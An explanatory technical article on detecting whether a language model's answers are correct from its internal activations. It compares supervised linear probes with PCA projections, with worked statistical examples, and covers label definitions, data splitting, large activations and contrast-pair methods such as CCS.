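# Supervised probes and unsupervised projections for detecting correctness in model activations

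## What is a correctness signal, and how do probes and projections look for it?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. A correctness signal is any pattern in these numbers that differs between right and wrong answers. A reliable signal would be useful for flagging mistakes when the right answer isn't available. Such signals are also of scientific interest because a model may hold information internally that its output does not show.

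Researchers look for correctness signals in two main ways. They can train a classifier, called a supervised probe, on activations from examples labeled right or wrong. Or they can use an unsupervised projection, most often principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces the activations to a few directions without using labels, and then check whether right and wrong examples separate. The two methods often give different results for the same model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied multiple-choice questions and saw right and wrong options separate in PCA plots of the middle layers, while their probes could still tell the options apart in the last layers.

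### Inside one prompt

Consider this prompt:

```
Question: What is 14 x 14?
Options:
(A) 186
(B) 196
(C) 197
(D) 206
Answer: (
```

The layout follows Wong and colleagues. The question and the wrong answer 197 come from an example in Lu (2026), *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, and the other options are made up. Suppose the model continues with C, when the right letter is B.

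The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then maps each token to a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Wong and colleagues used two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36.

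Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "197" can come to depend on "14 x 14". A small feed-forward network (the MLP) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out normalisation, as

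$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its share. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Because layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token (here the open bracket) into a probability for every possible next token.

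For a forty-token prompt, a 28-layer model produces 1,120 activations, and the researcher has to choose among them. The choice limits what the researcher can find because these models process text from left to right. The activation at the line break after "(B) 196" cannot depend on options C and D, and the activation at the question mark cannot depend on any of the options.

### Four things that papers call correctness

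In this literature, "correctness" refers to at least four different targets, and a result about one may not hold for another.

Some papers use "correctness" to mean the truth of a statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the model receives sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers take the activation at the final token. The label depends only on whether the statement is true, so "14 x 14 = 196" is labeled true and "14 x 14 = 197" is labeled false, whatever the model would have answered.

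Other papers use "correctness" to mean whether a proposed answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) gives the model a question followed by one candidate answer. Each question has one right candidate and one wrong one, and the wrong one comes from the model's own output where possible. Wong and colleagues instead present a list of options and read the activations at the line break after each one. This kind of correctness is close to the truth of a statement, but an answer such as "196" is true or false only when paired with a question.

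A third group of papers tries to predict whether the model's answer will be right before the model gives it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, saved the activation at the question's last token, before the model had written anything, and then graded the model's answer. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predict success from activations that precede the answer. The label here depends on both the model and the facts, because the same question gets a 1 for a model that can answer it and a 0 for one that cannot.

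Finally, a probe can look for the option the model will choose, whether or not it is correct. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a probe to predict the model's final yes-or-no answer from activations at the last token before the model begins to reason. The researchers shuffled which letter stood for which answer so that the probe could not succeed by detecting the letter alone.

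For the running example, in which the model wrongly answers C, the labels look like this:

| Target | What carries a label | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | "14 x 14 = 196" and "14 x 14 = 197" | true, false |
| Rightness of an offered option | options A, B, C, D | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Whether the coming answer will be right | the question as a whole | 0 |
| Which option the model will choose | options A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

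If the model had answered B, the labels for correctness and for the model's choice would have been identical. The two sets of labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong, and then on only two of the four options. If the model is 90% accurate, they agree on 95% of the options, so a probe that perfectly tracked the model's choice and nothing else would reach 95% accuracy on the correctness labels.

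Wong and colleagues define the label ambiguously, in one place as the correct option and in another as the option that the model will select as correct. Their questions come from ARC-Easy, a set of elementary and middle-school science questions, so the two definitions probably pick out the same option most of the time. This overlap makes it unclear which of the two their result concerns.

An experiment can distinguish the model's answer from the true answer by including enough problems that the model gets wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 800 three-digit additions chosen so that the model was right on half. They trained probes on the activations at the equals sign for three labels: the first digit of the model's output, the first digit of the true sum, and whether the two matched. For each label,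 the better probes passed 90% accuracy in the late layers. The same activation can therefore carry information about both the true answer and the wrong answer the model is about to give, and the researcher's choice of label determines which one the probe finds. To check whether the probes for the true sum had simply learned to add, Sun and colleagues also decoded the two input numbers. They could do this at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy per digit, but the sum became decodable only much deeper. They cautiously interpret the probes as refining partial, noisy information about the sum that is already in the residual stream.

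Labels also come from people. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but they don't know in advance how the model classes that sentence. In the 14 x 14 example, a follow-up prompt asked whether the answer 197 was correct, and the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu treats this self-judgement as a separate variable. It usually agrees with actual correctness, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could be tracking either one.

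### Training a linear probe

Suppose the target is whether an offered option is right. The researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the activation at the line break after each option, at one layer. The 2,365 four-option questions in the ARC-Easy test set give 9,460 activations per layer. The researcher labels each activation $y = 1$ if the option is right and $y = 0$ if it is wrong, then often rescales every coordinate to the same spread.

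Next comes the fitting. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses both to minimise the cross-entropy, $-[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, averaged over the training examples, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of coordinates, and a probe with that many weights can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Fitting the probe does not change the language model's weights.

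Finally, the researcher scores the probe on questions that weren't used to fit it. Most studies repeat the procedure at every layer or every few layers. Studies that then report the best layer need separate data to choose it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions solely for choosing the layer.

The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. Difference in means and linear discriminant analysis are quicker ways to get such a direction. The first subtracts the average activation of the wrong cases from the average of the right ones, $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The second multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which gives less weight to directions in which activations of the same class vary widely.

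When a probe succeeds on held-out data, that kind of classifier can decode the target, so any report of the result should specify the kind. Sun and colleagues tried a regression that placed the ten digits on a straight number line, and it failed at every layer. On the same activations, a logistic regression with a separate weight vector for each digit did well in the late layers. The digits lay roughly on a circle, which a single straight line cannot fit.

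### Projecting without labels

PCA can start from the same 9,460 activations. The researcher first centres them by subtracting the average activation $\bar h$ from each. The first principal component is then the direction of unit length along which the centred activations vary most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(v^\top (h_i - \bar h)\right)^2.$$

The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation, computes all the components at once. This gives each activation a coordinate on every component. Researchers usually keep the first two coordinates, plot each activation as a dot, and colour the dots by label to see whether the colours separate. They can also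 use a threshold on a single coordinate as a classifier, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they need some outside knowledge to decide which side means "right".

Sun and colleagues made such plots from their additions, colouring each dot by the hundreds digit of the true sum. At layer 15 the colours were mixed together, but at layer 25 they formed clusters around a ring. They added the colours after the projection, so the digits did not affect where the dots fell.

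PCA finds the directions in which the activations differ most, for whatever reason, while a probe finds the direction that best predicts a chosen label. Randomly shuffling the labels therefore changes the probe's $w$ but not the PCA components. The two methods find the same direction only when the label is among the largest sources of variation in the activations. Some unlabelled methods try to make this happen by giving the model pairs of opposite answers.

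Probes and projections can also be combined. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs the same 48 layers four times per token. Kirin joined activations from several layers and passes into vectors of 24,576 numbers, reduced them with PCA, and then fitted a logistic regression. This probe uses labels, but it can use only the information that the retained components preserve. Kirin chose the number of components by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the training data and tests on the rest.

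### Scoring, and keeping questions together

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If each question has four options and only one is right, a classifier that labels every option as wrong is 75% accurate. Most of these studies therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two right options the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong options 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong option, the right option scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it doesn't change if you multiply all the scores by the same positive number or add a constant to them.

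Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's coming answer would be right, and report AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on trivia questions across six models. When they applied the same directions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.60.

All of these scores depend on how the researcher divides the data into training and test sets. The four options of the 14 x 14 question have similar activations because they share a question. If option B is in the training set and option D is in the test set, a probe with thousands of weights can learn to recognise the question and score higher as a result. The risk is greater when the data include several sampled answers per question, because answers to a hard question tend to be wrong together. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the data by question, so that everything belonging to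 one question goes into the same set. Wong and colleagues, Lu and Kirin all do this. Kirin did so after a random split in an earlier paper on the same model put near-copies of test items into the training set and inflated the results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the tokens of a reasoning chain in the same set, so that no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

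Even with data split by question, a probe for whether the coming answer will be right can do well by telling hard questions from easy ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, computed by a separate model. On trivia, the classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so difficulty visible in the question could account for much of the probe's score there. When both methods were trained on trivia but tested on questions about cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, the probe did better for all six models.

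A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty is equal for both. Kirin's probe, which used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, had an AUROC of 0.758 across questions. When both answers were to the same question, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from 73 pairs and could easily be off by ten points, but difficulty alone would not easily explain the result.

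## Why can a projection miss a difference that a probe finds?

PCA and a probe can disagree even with unlimited data because they rank directions by different quantities. Suppose there are two equally large classes of activations, right and wrong, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and difference in means $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Suppose also that activations scatter around their class mean in the same way in both classes, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$. The within-class variance along a unit vector $v$ is then $v^\top \Sigma_W v$.

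The overall average lies halfway between the class averages, so each class sits $\delta/2$ away from it, on opposite sides. Pooling the classes adds

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)^\top + \tfrac12\left(-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\left(-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)^\top = \tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top$$

to the scatter within them, and the total covariance is

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

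PCA uses only $\Sigma_T$. Its first component is the direction that maximises

$$v^\top \Sigma_T v = v^\top \Sigma_W v + \tfrac14 (v^\top \delta)^2.$$

The first term on the right is scatter within the classes and the second is separation between them. A direction with enough scatter ranks first even if it doesn't separate the classes at all.

A linear classifier needs the separation to be large relative to the scatter. It does best along the direction that maximises the ratio

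$$\frac{(v^\top \delta)^2}{v^\top \Sigma_W v},$$

which is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, the linear discriminant direction from the previous section. Within-class scatter therefore raises a direction's rank in PCA and lowers its value to a classifier. Niu, Hao and Dong (2017), in *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications*, set out both criteria and note that there is "no guarantee" that the top components discriminate well. They also join the two methods with a single dial. If you multiply the between-class term by a number $\gamma$ before extracting components, $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary PCA, and as $\gamma$ grows the first component turns towards the difference in means.

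If the scatter is equal in every direction, PCA and the classifier agree, because only $\delta$ distinguishes one direction from another. The factor $\tfrac14$ assumes balanced classes. When a fraction $\pi$ of the cases are right, it becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$. For four-option questions with one right option, $\pi = \tfrac14$ and the factor is 3/16, so the class difference adds a quarter less variance than it would with balanced classes.

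The full set of principal components only rotates the data, so it preserves the difference between the classes, but that difference may appear only in later components. Niu and colleagues prove that if the within-class scatter is large in $s$ directions and equal in all the others, the first $s+1$ components contain the best direction for separating two classes. A researcher who plots only two components when $s$ is 50 may see no separation between the classes.

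### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates and that the target is whether an offered option is right. The first coordinate depends on the topic of the question. It follows a normal distribution with variance 100, the same for right and wrong options. The second coordinate averages +1 for right options and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Then

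$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_T = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component is the topic axis, which accounts for 98.8% of the variance. Topic has the same distribution in both classes, so this component's AUROC is 0.5.

The second axis has 1.25/101.25 of the variance, or about 1.2%. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn right option scores higher on it than a randomly drawn wrong option. Their scores differ by 2 on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is $\sqrt{0.25+0.25} \approx 0.71$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/0.71) \approx 0.998$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The discriminant direction is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta = (0, 8)$, which points along this axis. For PCA to put this axis first, the class means would have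 to lie at about ±10 instead of ±1.

With two coordinates, a scatter plot would still show two bands. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and topic, wording and position in the text may each cause variation in many of them. Even a difference this clear could easily be in the thirtieth component, where a scatter plot of the first two would miss it.

The same example shows how a PCA plot can change from layer to layer while the correctness signal stays the same. If the topic variance were 1 in a middle layer, the first component would be the correctness axis, which has a variance of 1.25. If the topic variance then grew to 100 in later layers, the first component would switch to topic, but a probe would score 0.998 in both cases. This may explain why the probes of Wong and colleagues still worked in the last layers after the separation in their PCA plots had faded. The plots aren't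 enough to establish this, because a change in the correctness signal itself could look similar.

To separate right options from wrong ones well, a probe may need to account for the within-class scatter as well as the labels. Suppose the right options also average 2 units higher on the topic axis, so that $\delta = (2, 2)$. The difference in means, which uses only the labels, now points diagonally. Its scores therefore include the topic scatter, and its AUROC is only about 0.61. The discriminant direction, which also accounts for the scatter, becomes $(0.02, 8)$. It gives topic almost no weight, and its AUROC is still about 0.998.

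A similar effect seems to occur in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares activations for ordinary and modified prompts across six properties, including risk. The six difference-in-means vectors pointed in similar directions, which the paper attributes to a shared component that indicates only that the prompt had been modified. The six trained probes had nearly perpendicular weight vectors. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest cosine between any two was 0.15 and the average was 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In the second model, Llama-4-Scout, the probes were less accurate but just as close to perpendicular, as one would expect if part of the effect were noise.

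### Too few examples

With limited data, PCA can also miss a class difference even when no other direction has unusually high variance. Suppose activations have $p = 4{,}096$ coordinates, each with independent normal noise of variance 1, and the class means lie at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with squared length $\|\mu\|^2 = 1.69$. The variance is then 2.69 along $\mu$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction, which statisticians call a spiked covariance model. With unlimited data, the first component would lie exactly along $\mu$, and a threshold at zero would classify $\Phi(1.3)$, or 90.3%, of the activations correctly.

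With $n$ samples, the researcher only has estimates of these variances, and there are a great many directions in which an estimate can come out too high by chance. For large $n$ and $p$, the largest variance that pure noise produces in the sample is close to

$$\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

With 1,000 samples, the largest sample variance of the noise in any direction is about 9.1, although its true variance is 1 in every direction. The variance along the class difference is only 2.69, so the top component follows whichever noise direction happened to vary most and misses the class difference.

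Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that the largest sample variance changes its behaviour abruptly at a critical signal strength, and the threshold now carries their names. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, give its modern form. If the variance along the signal direction is $\lambda$ and the noise variance is 1, the top component carries information about the signal only when

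$$\lambda > 1 + \sqrt{p/n}.$$

Here $\lambda = 1 + \|\mu\|^2$, so the condition becomes $n > p/\|\mu\|^4 = 4{,}096/2.856$, or about 1,434 samples.

How good is the component above the threshold? Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the squared cosine between the top component and the true direction:

$$R^2 = \frac{n\|\mu\|^4/p - 1}{n\|\mu\|^4/p + \|\mu\|^2}, \qquad n \ge p/\|\mu\|^4,$$

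and zero below that. Nadler's model multiplies a fixed vector by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Two equal classes at $\pm\mu$ fit this model, with the random number equal to +1 or −1. Activations projected onto the component average $\pm R\|\mu\|$ with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold at zero classifies $\Phi(R\|\mu\|)$ of them correctly. For 10,000 samples,

$$R^2 = \frac{6.973 - 1}{6.973 + 1.69} \approx 0.689,$$

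which gives $R\|\mu\| \approx 1.08$ and an accuracy of 86.0%.

Now let the researcher use labels. Half the difference in means is $\mu$ plus noise, and the noise has variance $1/n$ in each coordinate. Over $p$ coordinates the squared length of the noise is about $p/n$. The squared cosine with $\mu$ is therefore $\|\mu\|^2/(\|\mu\|^2 + p/n)$, and the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + p/n}}\right).$$

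This formula has no threshold. Every additional labelled example improves the estimate a little, starting from the first.

| Samples | Accuracy of first component | Accuracy of labelled difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 75.9% |
| 2,000 | 67.9% | 80.9% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.3% | 90.3% |

Tiomoko, Couillet and Pascal (2021) analysed the same comparison in *PCA-based Multi Task Learning* and found that the labelled method always does at least as well in this setting. They measure performance by the squared distance between the projected class means, and calculate the labelled method's advantage above the threshold as $16/(\tfrac{n}{p}\|2\mu\|^2 + 4)$. For 10,000 samples this is 0.78, which matches the value obtained by comparing the last column with the PCA column. The advantage shrinks as the number of samples or the distance between the classes increases.

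These formulas are exact only as $n$ and $p$ grow together without limit. Nadler shows that there is no perfectly sharp threshold at finite sizes. But the component can still lose the signal quite suddenly, when the largest variance due to noise exceeds the variance due to the signal. A real experiment with 1,000 samples would give a result near 50%, somewhat higher or lower by chance.

Feldman and colleagues report that whether another unlabelled method can do better than PCA below the threshold depends on the signal direction. If the direction is equally likely to point anywhere, no such method can estimate it. If it involves only a few coordinates, methods that set small covariances to zero can recover it where PCA fails. Both results assume that positions along the signal direction follow a normal distribution. Here the positions take two values, so the results apply only by analogy.

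The figure of 1,434 samples also doesn't carry over to any actual model. Noise in real activations is much stronger in some directions than in others. This can make the effective number of dimensions much smaller than 4,096, but it can also create high-variance noise directions that take the signal's place as the top component. The calculation is more useful as a warning about small datasets. Sun and colleagues had only 800 additions, and their PCA plot still showed the digits of the sum at layer 25, so the digits must have accounted for a lot of variance there. With the same 800 examples, a probe could have decoded a weaker signal that didn't show up in the plot.

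### Large activations, scaling and centring

In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with maxima of 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B. At the depths where such large values occur, one or two components are enough to capture 50% to 90% of the variance. In models whose activations grow gradually, it takes hundreds of components to capture the same share at every depth.

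Training produces this concentration. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the variance the first component explains in Pythia-160M, a small research model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles:

| Where in the model | Share of first component |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 92–93% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 64% |
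| After final normalisation | 6% |

In untrained copies of the model, the first component's share of the variance stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout. In the trained model's layers 3 to 6, the second component explained less than 1%, so everything else the model computes there, including correctness, must fit within the remaining 7% or so.

The large values often belong to a particular token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined six models and found that the first token's activations become extremely large in the middle layers. The paper proves that one such token can give the matrix of activations a single dominant direction. If a researcher pools all the tokens of a prompt, the first component may mostly separate the first token from the rest. Wong and colleagues read activations only at line breaks, which avoids the first token but not large values that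 occur elsewhere.

Centring removes a large value only if it is constant. Suppose one coordinate is 8,000 in every example. Subtracting the average eliminates it, while a singular value decomposition of the uncentred data would make it the first component. But if the value has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80, its variance is 6,400. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1, that one coordinate still accounts for 61% of the total variance after centring.

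Subtracting each question's own average from its four options would remove whatever the options share, which is the topic in the two-dimensional example. Methods based on pairs of opposite answers use the same idea, though in real pairs the difference between true and false answers sometimes still appears in a later component.

Scaling also changes the components. If the researcher divides both coordinates of the two-dimensional example by their standard deviations, each has variance 1, so topic no longer varies more than correctness. The components then lie on the diagonals, and each one mixes topic and correctness equally. With the sign chosen correctly, rescaling raises the first component's AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.88 without adding labels or examples.

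Rescaling works here only because topic had its own coordinate. If the data are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates contain the same mixture and already have equal variances, so rescaling has no effect and the first component is topic again. Rescaling should therefore help when a few coordinates have unusually large variances, but help much less when topic is spread over thousands of coordinates.

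A discriminant direction is not sensitive to the scale of each coordinate. If you multiply a coordinate by ten, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ gives it a tenth of the weight, and every score stays the same. The usual logistic probe is sensitive to scale, but less so than the projection. A signal in a coordinate with very small values needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages unless the researcher rescales the coordinates first.

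Normalisation inside the model is another form of scaling. Just before the output, the model rescales every activation to a common size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In Pythia-160M, this step reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%. Two researchers who both report studying the last layer could get quite different PCA plots if one read the activations before this step and the other after it.

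### Measuring variance and decodability separately

The argument so far predicts that a feature can be easy to decode while accounting for little of the variance. Several experiments measure both.

In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then on another, and a linear probe could identify from the activations which dataset an item came from. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components. Those components explained less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance, respectively, and the first ten together explained less than 30%. No single direction dominated, so a giant coordinate can't explain why PCA missed the difference.

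Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, estimated shares of variance directly with an encoding probe. This is a regression that reverses the usual probe by predicting the activations from a list of known features. They fit it once with every feature and once with a feature left out, and the rise in unexplained variance is that feature's own contribution. They applied it mainly to wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model, using about 230,000 short frames of audiobook recordings labelled with the speaker, the speech sound and various acoustic measurements.

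The clearest result comes from a version of the model trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds better than the baseline. Yet from about layer 7 onwards, leaving the phonetic features out of the regression barely increased the unexplained variance, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised it to almost 100%. PCA on those layers would presumably show almost nothing except differences between speakers.

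The two measures can rank features in opposite orders. In the original wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, the phonetic features contributed more than the speaker features. The two accuracies are hard to compare because one task has many more classes than the other. The contributions are also hard to compare, because a feature described by more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues cut their 100-number description of word meaning to 25 numbers, it kept on average only 57% of its contribution. The result for the speaker-trained model doesn't depend much on this, because its phonetic contribution is close to zero.

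Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, counted how many directions supervised and unsupervised methods need to predict brain activity from a language model's activations. The brain activity was recorded while people listened to stories or watched a film, and the activations were for the words in them. They reduced the activations in two ways, with PCA and with reduced-rank regression, and fitted the same kind of regression to each result. PCA is unsupervised. Reduced-rank regression first predicts the brain recordings from the full activations and then keeps the directions that matter most for those predictions, so the recordings serve as labels.

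For both weakly and strongly predictable recording sites, the guided reduction needed tens of directions to reach 99% of the best performance, with an average of 20 in one dataset, while PCA generally needed hundreds. This held for three datasets and for models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. Overfitting to particular brains is an unlikely explanation, because directions learned from some participants also worked for a participant whose recordings weren't used to choose them. The gap narrows when the criterion is looser than 99%.

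Brain activity is a much richer target than a label of right or wrong, so the figure of 20 is weak evidence of how many directions correctness needs. The drawback of choosing directions by variance still applies to correctness. PCA did retain the information, but only after hundreds of components.

Neuroscientists had met the same problem in brain recordings. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014) analysed recordings of 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, which had to judge which of two vibrations was faster. About 90% of the signal variance followed the time course of the trial, regardless of the stimulus or the monkey's decision. Linear weights could still recover the stimulus and the decision. Ordinary PCA gave components that mixed time course, stimulus and decision. Demixed PCA, which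 uses the experimental conditions as labels, separated them and explained almost as much variance in total. The analysis included only trials on which the monkey answered correctly, so it could not separate the monkey's decision from the right answer.

A common compromise is to compute components without labels and then use labels to choose among them. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which looks for a direction that separates two languages, computes 150 principal components and picks the one on which the languages differ most relative to their spread. In the two-dimensional example, this method would select the correctness axis. The chosen direction is supervised, though, and the best of 150 components will separate the training data a little by chance, so the researcher still has to test it on new examples.

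### Structure that is not in the data

PCA can also show a pattern that isn't there. In the best-known case, dimensionality reduction tends to produce components shaped like sine waves from signals that change smoothly over time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, even when nothing in the signals oscillates (Shinn, 2023). Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* and point out that very different datasets can have identical principal components. PCA depends only on the covariance, and in the two-dimensional example the second coordinate would have a variance of 1.25 whether it came from two tight clusters or one broad cloud.

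Plotting one of these spurious waves against another gives a smooth curve that is easy to mistake for a real finding. Plots that follow a token's activation from layer to layer seem especially prone to this, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream are similar, and that similarity alone can make the path curve.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to rule this out when a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei arranged the numbers of protons and neutrons in a helix. They set all but the first few components to zero, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of the network. The network kept most of its accuracy, so those components contained information it used. They also looked for features that smoothness would not produce, and found that even and odd numbers separated. When they fitted a helix to the points and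 changed its length and radius, the predicted binding energies changed systematically. Researchers could run the same tests on the ring of digits that Sun and colleagues found, since part of its shape might come from neighbouring numbers having similar activations.

A principal component can explain a lot of variance and reappear in new data without corresponding to a single underlying variable. Hope, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, generated artificial data from known hidden variables and measured how often each component corresponded to exactly one of them. The average rate was 58% with two hidden variables and 20% with ten. It was 45% when the hidden variables were uncorrelated and 30% when their correlation averaged about 0.5. Neither the variance a component explained nor its replication in a second sample reliably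 identified the components that matched. Replication is not a reliable test because a second sample with the same covariance produces the same mixture of hidden variables.

Correlated variables can easily mislead when the target is whether the model's coming answer will be right, because some topics are harder than others. In the two-coordinate example, if questions the model will get right average 10 units (one standard deviation) higher on the topic axis, the first component is still almost entirely topic, but its AUROC is now about 0.76. The plot shows two overlapping clouds that could easily be mistaken for a correctness signal.

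## Can pairing opposite answers make an unlabelled method work?

If differences in topic keep PCA from finding correctness, a researcher can try to remove them first. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this by answering every question both ways. "Is 14 x 14 = 196?" becomes two inputs, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The two inputs share topic, wording and length, and the researcher knows that exactly one gives the right answer without having to know which. The target is therefore whether an offered answer is right. For tasks without yes-or-no answers, researchers can use other opposites, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

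### What pairing removes

Suppose activations have three coordinates, for topic, answer word and rightness:

| Input | Topic | Answer word | Rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 14 x 14 = 196? Yes | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Is 14 x 14 = 196? No | 10 | −3 | −1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? Yes | −10 | 3 | −1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? No | −10 | −3 | 1 |

The variances of the three coordinates are 100, 9 and 1, so ordinary PCA puts rightness last. Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" activation, (0, 3, 0), from the "Yes" inputs and the average "No" activation, (0, −3, 0), from the "No" inputs. This sets the answer-word coordinate to zero everywhere. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation of the same question then cancels the topic. The differences are (0, 0, 2) for the first question and (0, 0, −2) for the second, so only rightness still varies.

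CRC-TPC runs PCA on these differences and keeps the first component. Questions on one side of zero get the answer "Yes" and those on the other side get "No".

CCS works on the two activations separately. It gives each a probability of being right, $p = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b)$, and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}},$$

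where $p^+$ belongs to the "Yes" input and $p^-$ to the "No" input. Suppose $b = 0$ and $\theta$ has a weight of 0.027 on topic and 1.12 on rightness. For the first question, the scores are 0.27 + 1.12 = 1.39 and 0.27 − 1.12 = −0.85, which correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. The consistency term is (1.10 − 1)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.30² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. The small weight on topic raised both probabilities, which is why they add up to more than one. Without that weight they would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the loss would fall to 0.06. To answer the question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.75 for "Yes".

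Each term has a trivial solution on its own. Two probabilities of 0.5 make the consistency term zero, and two probabilities of 0 do the same for the confidence term. With both terms, a probe that ignores its input has the lowest loss when it always outputs 0.4, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

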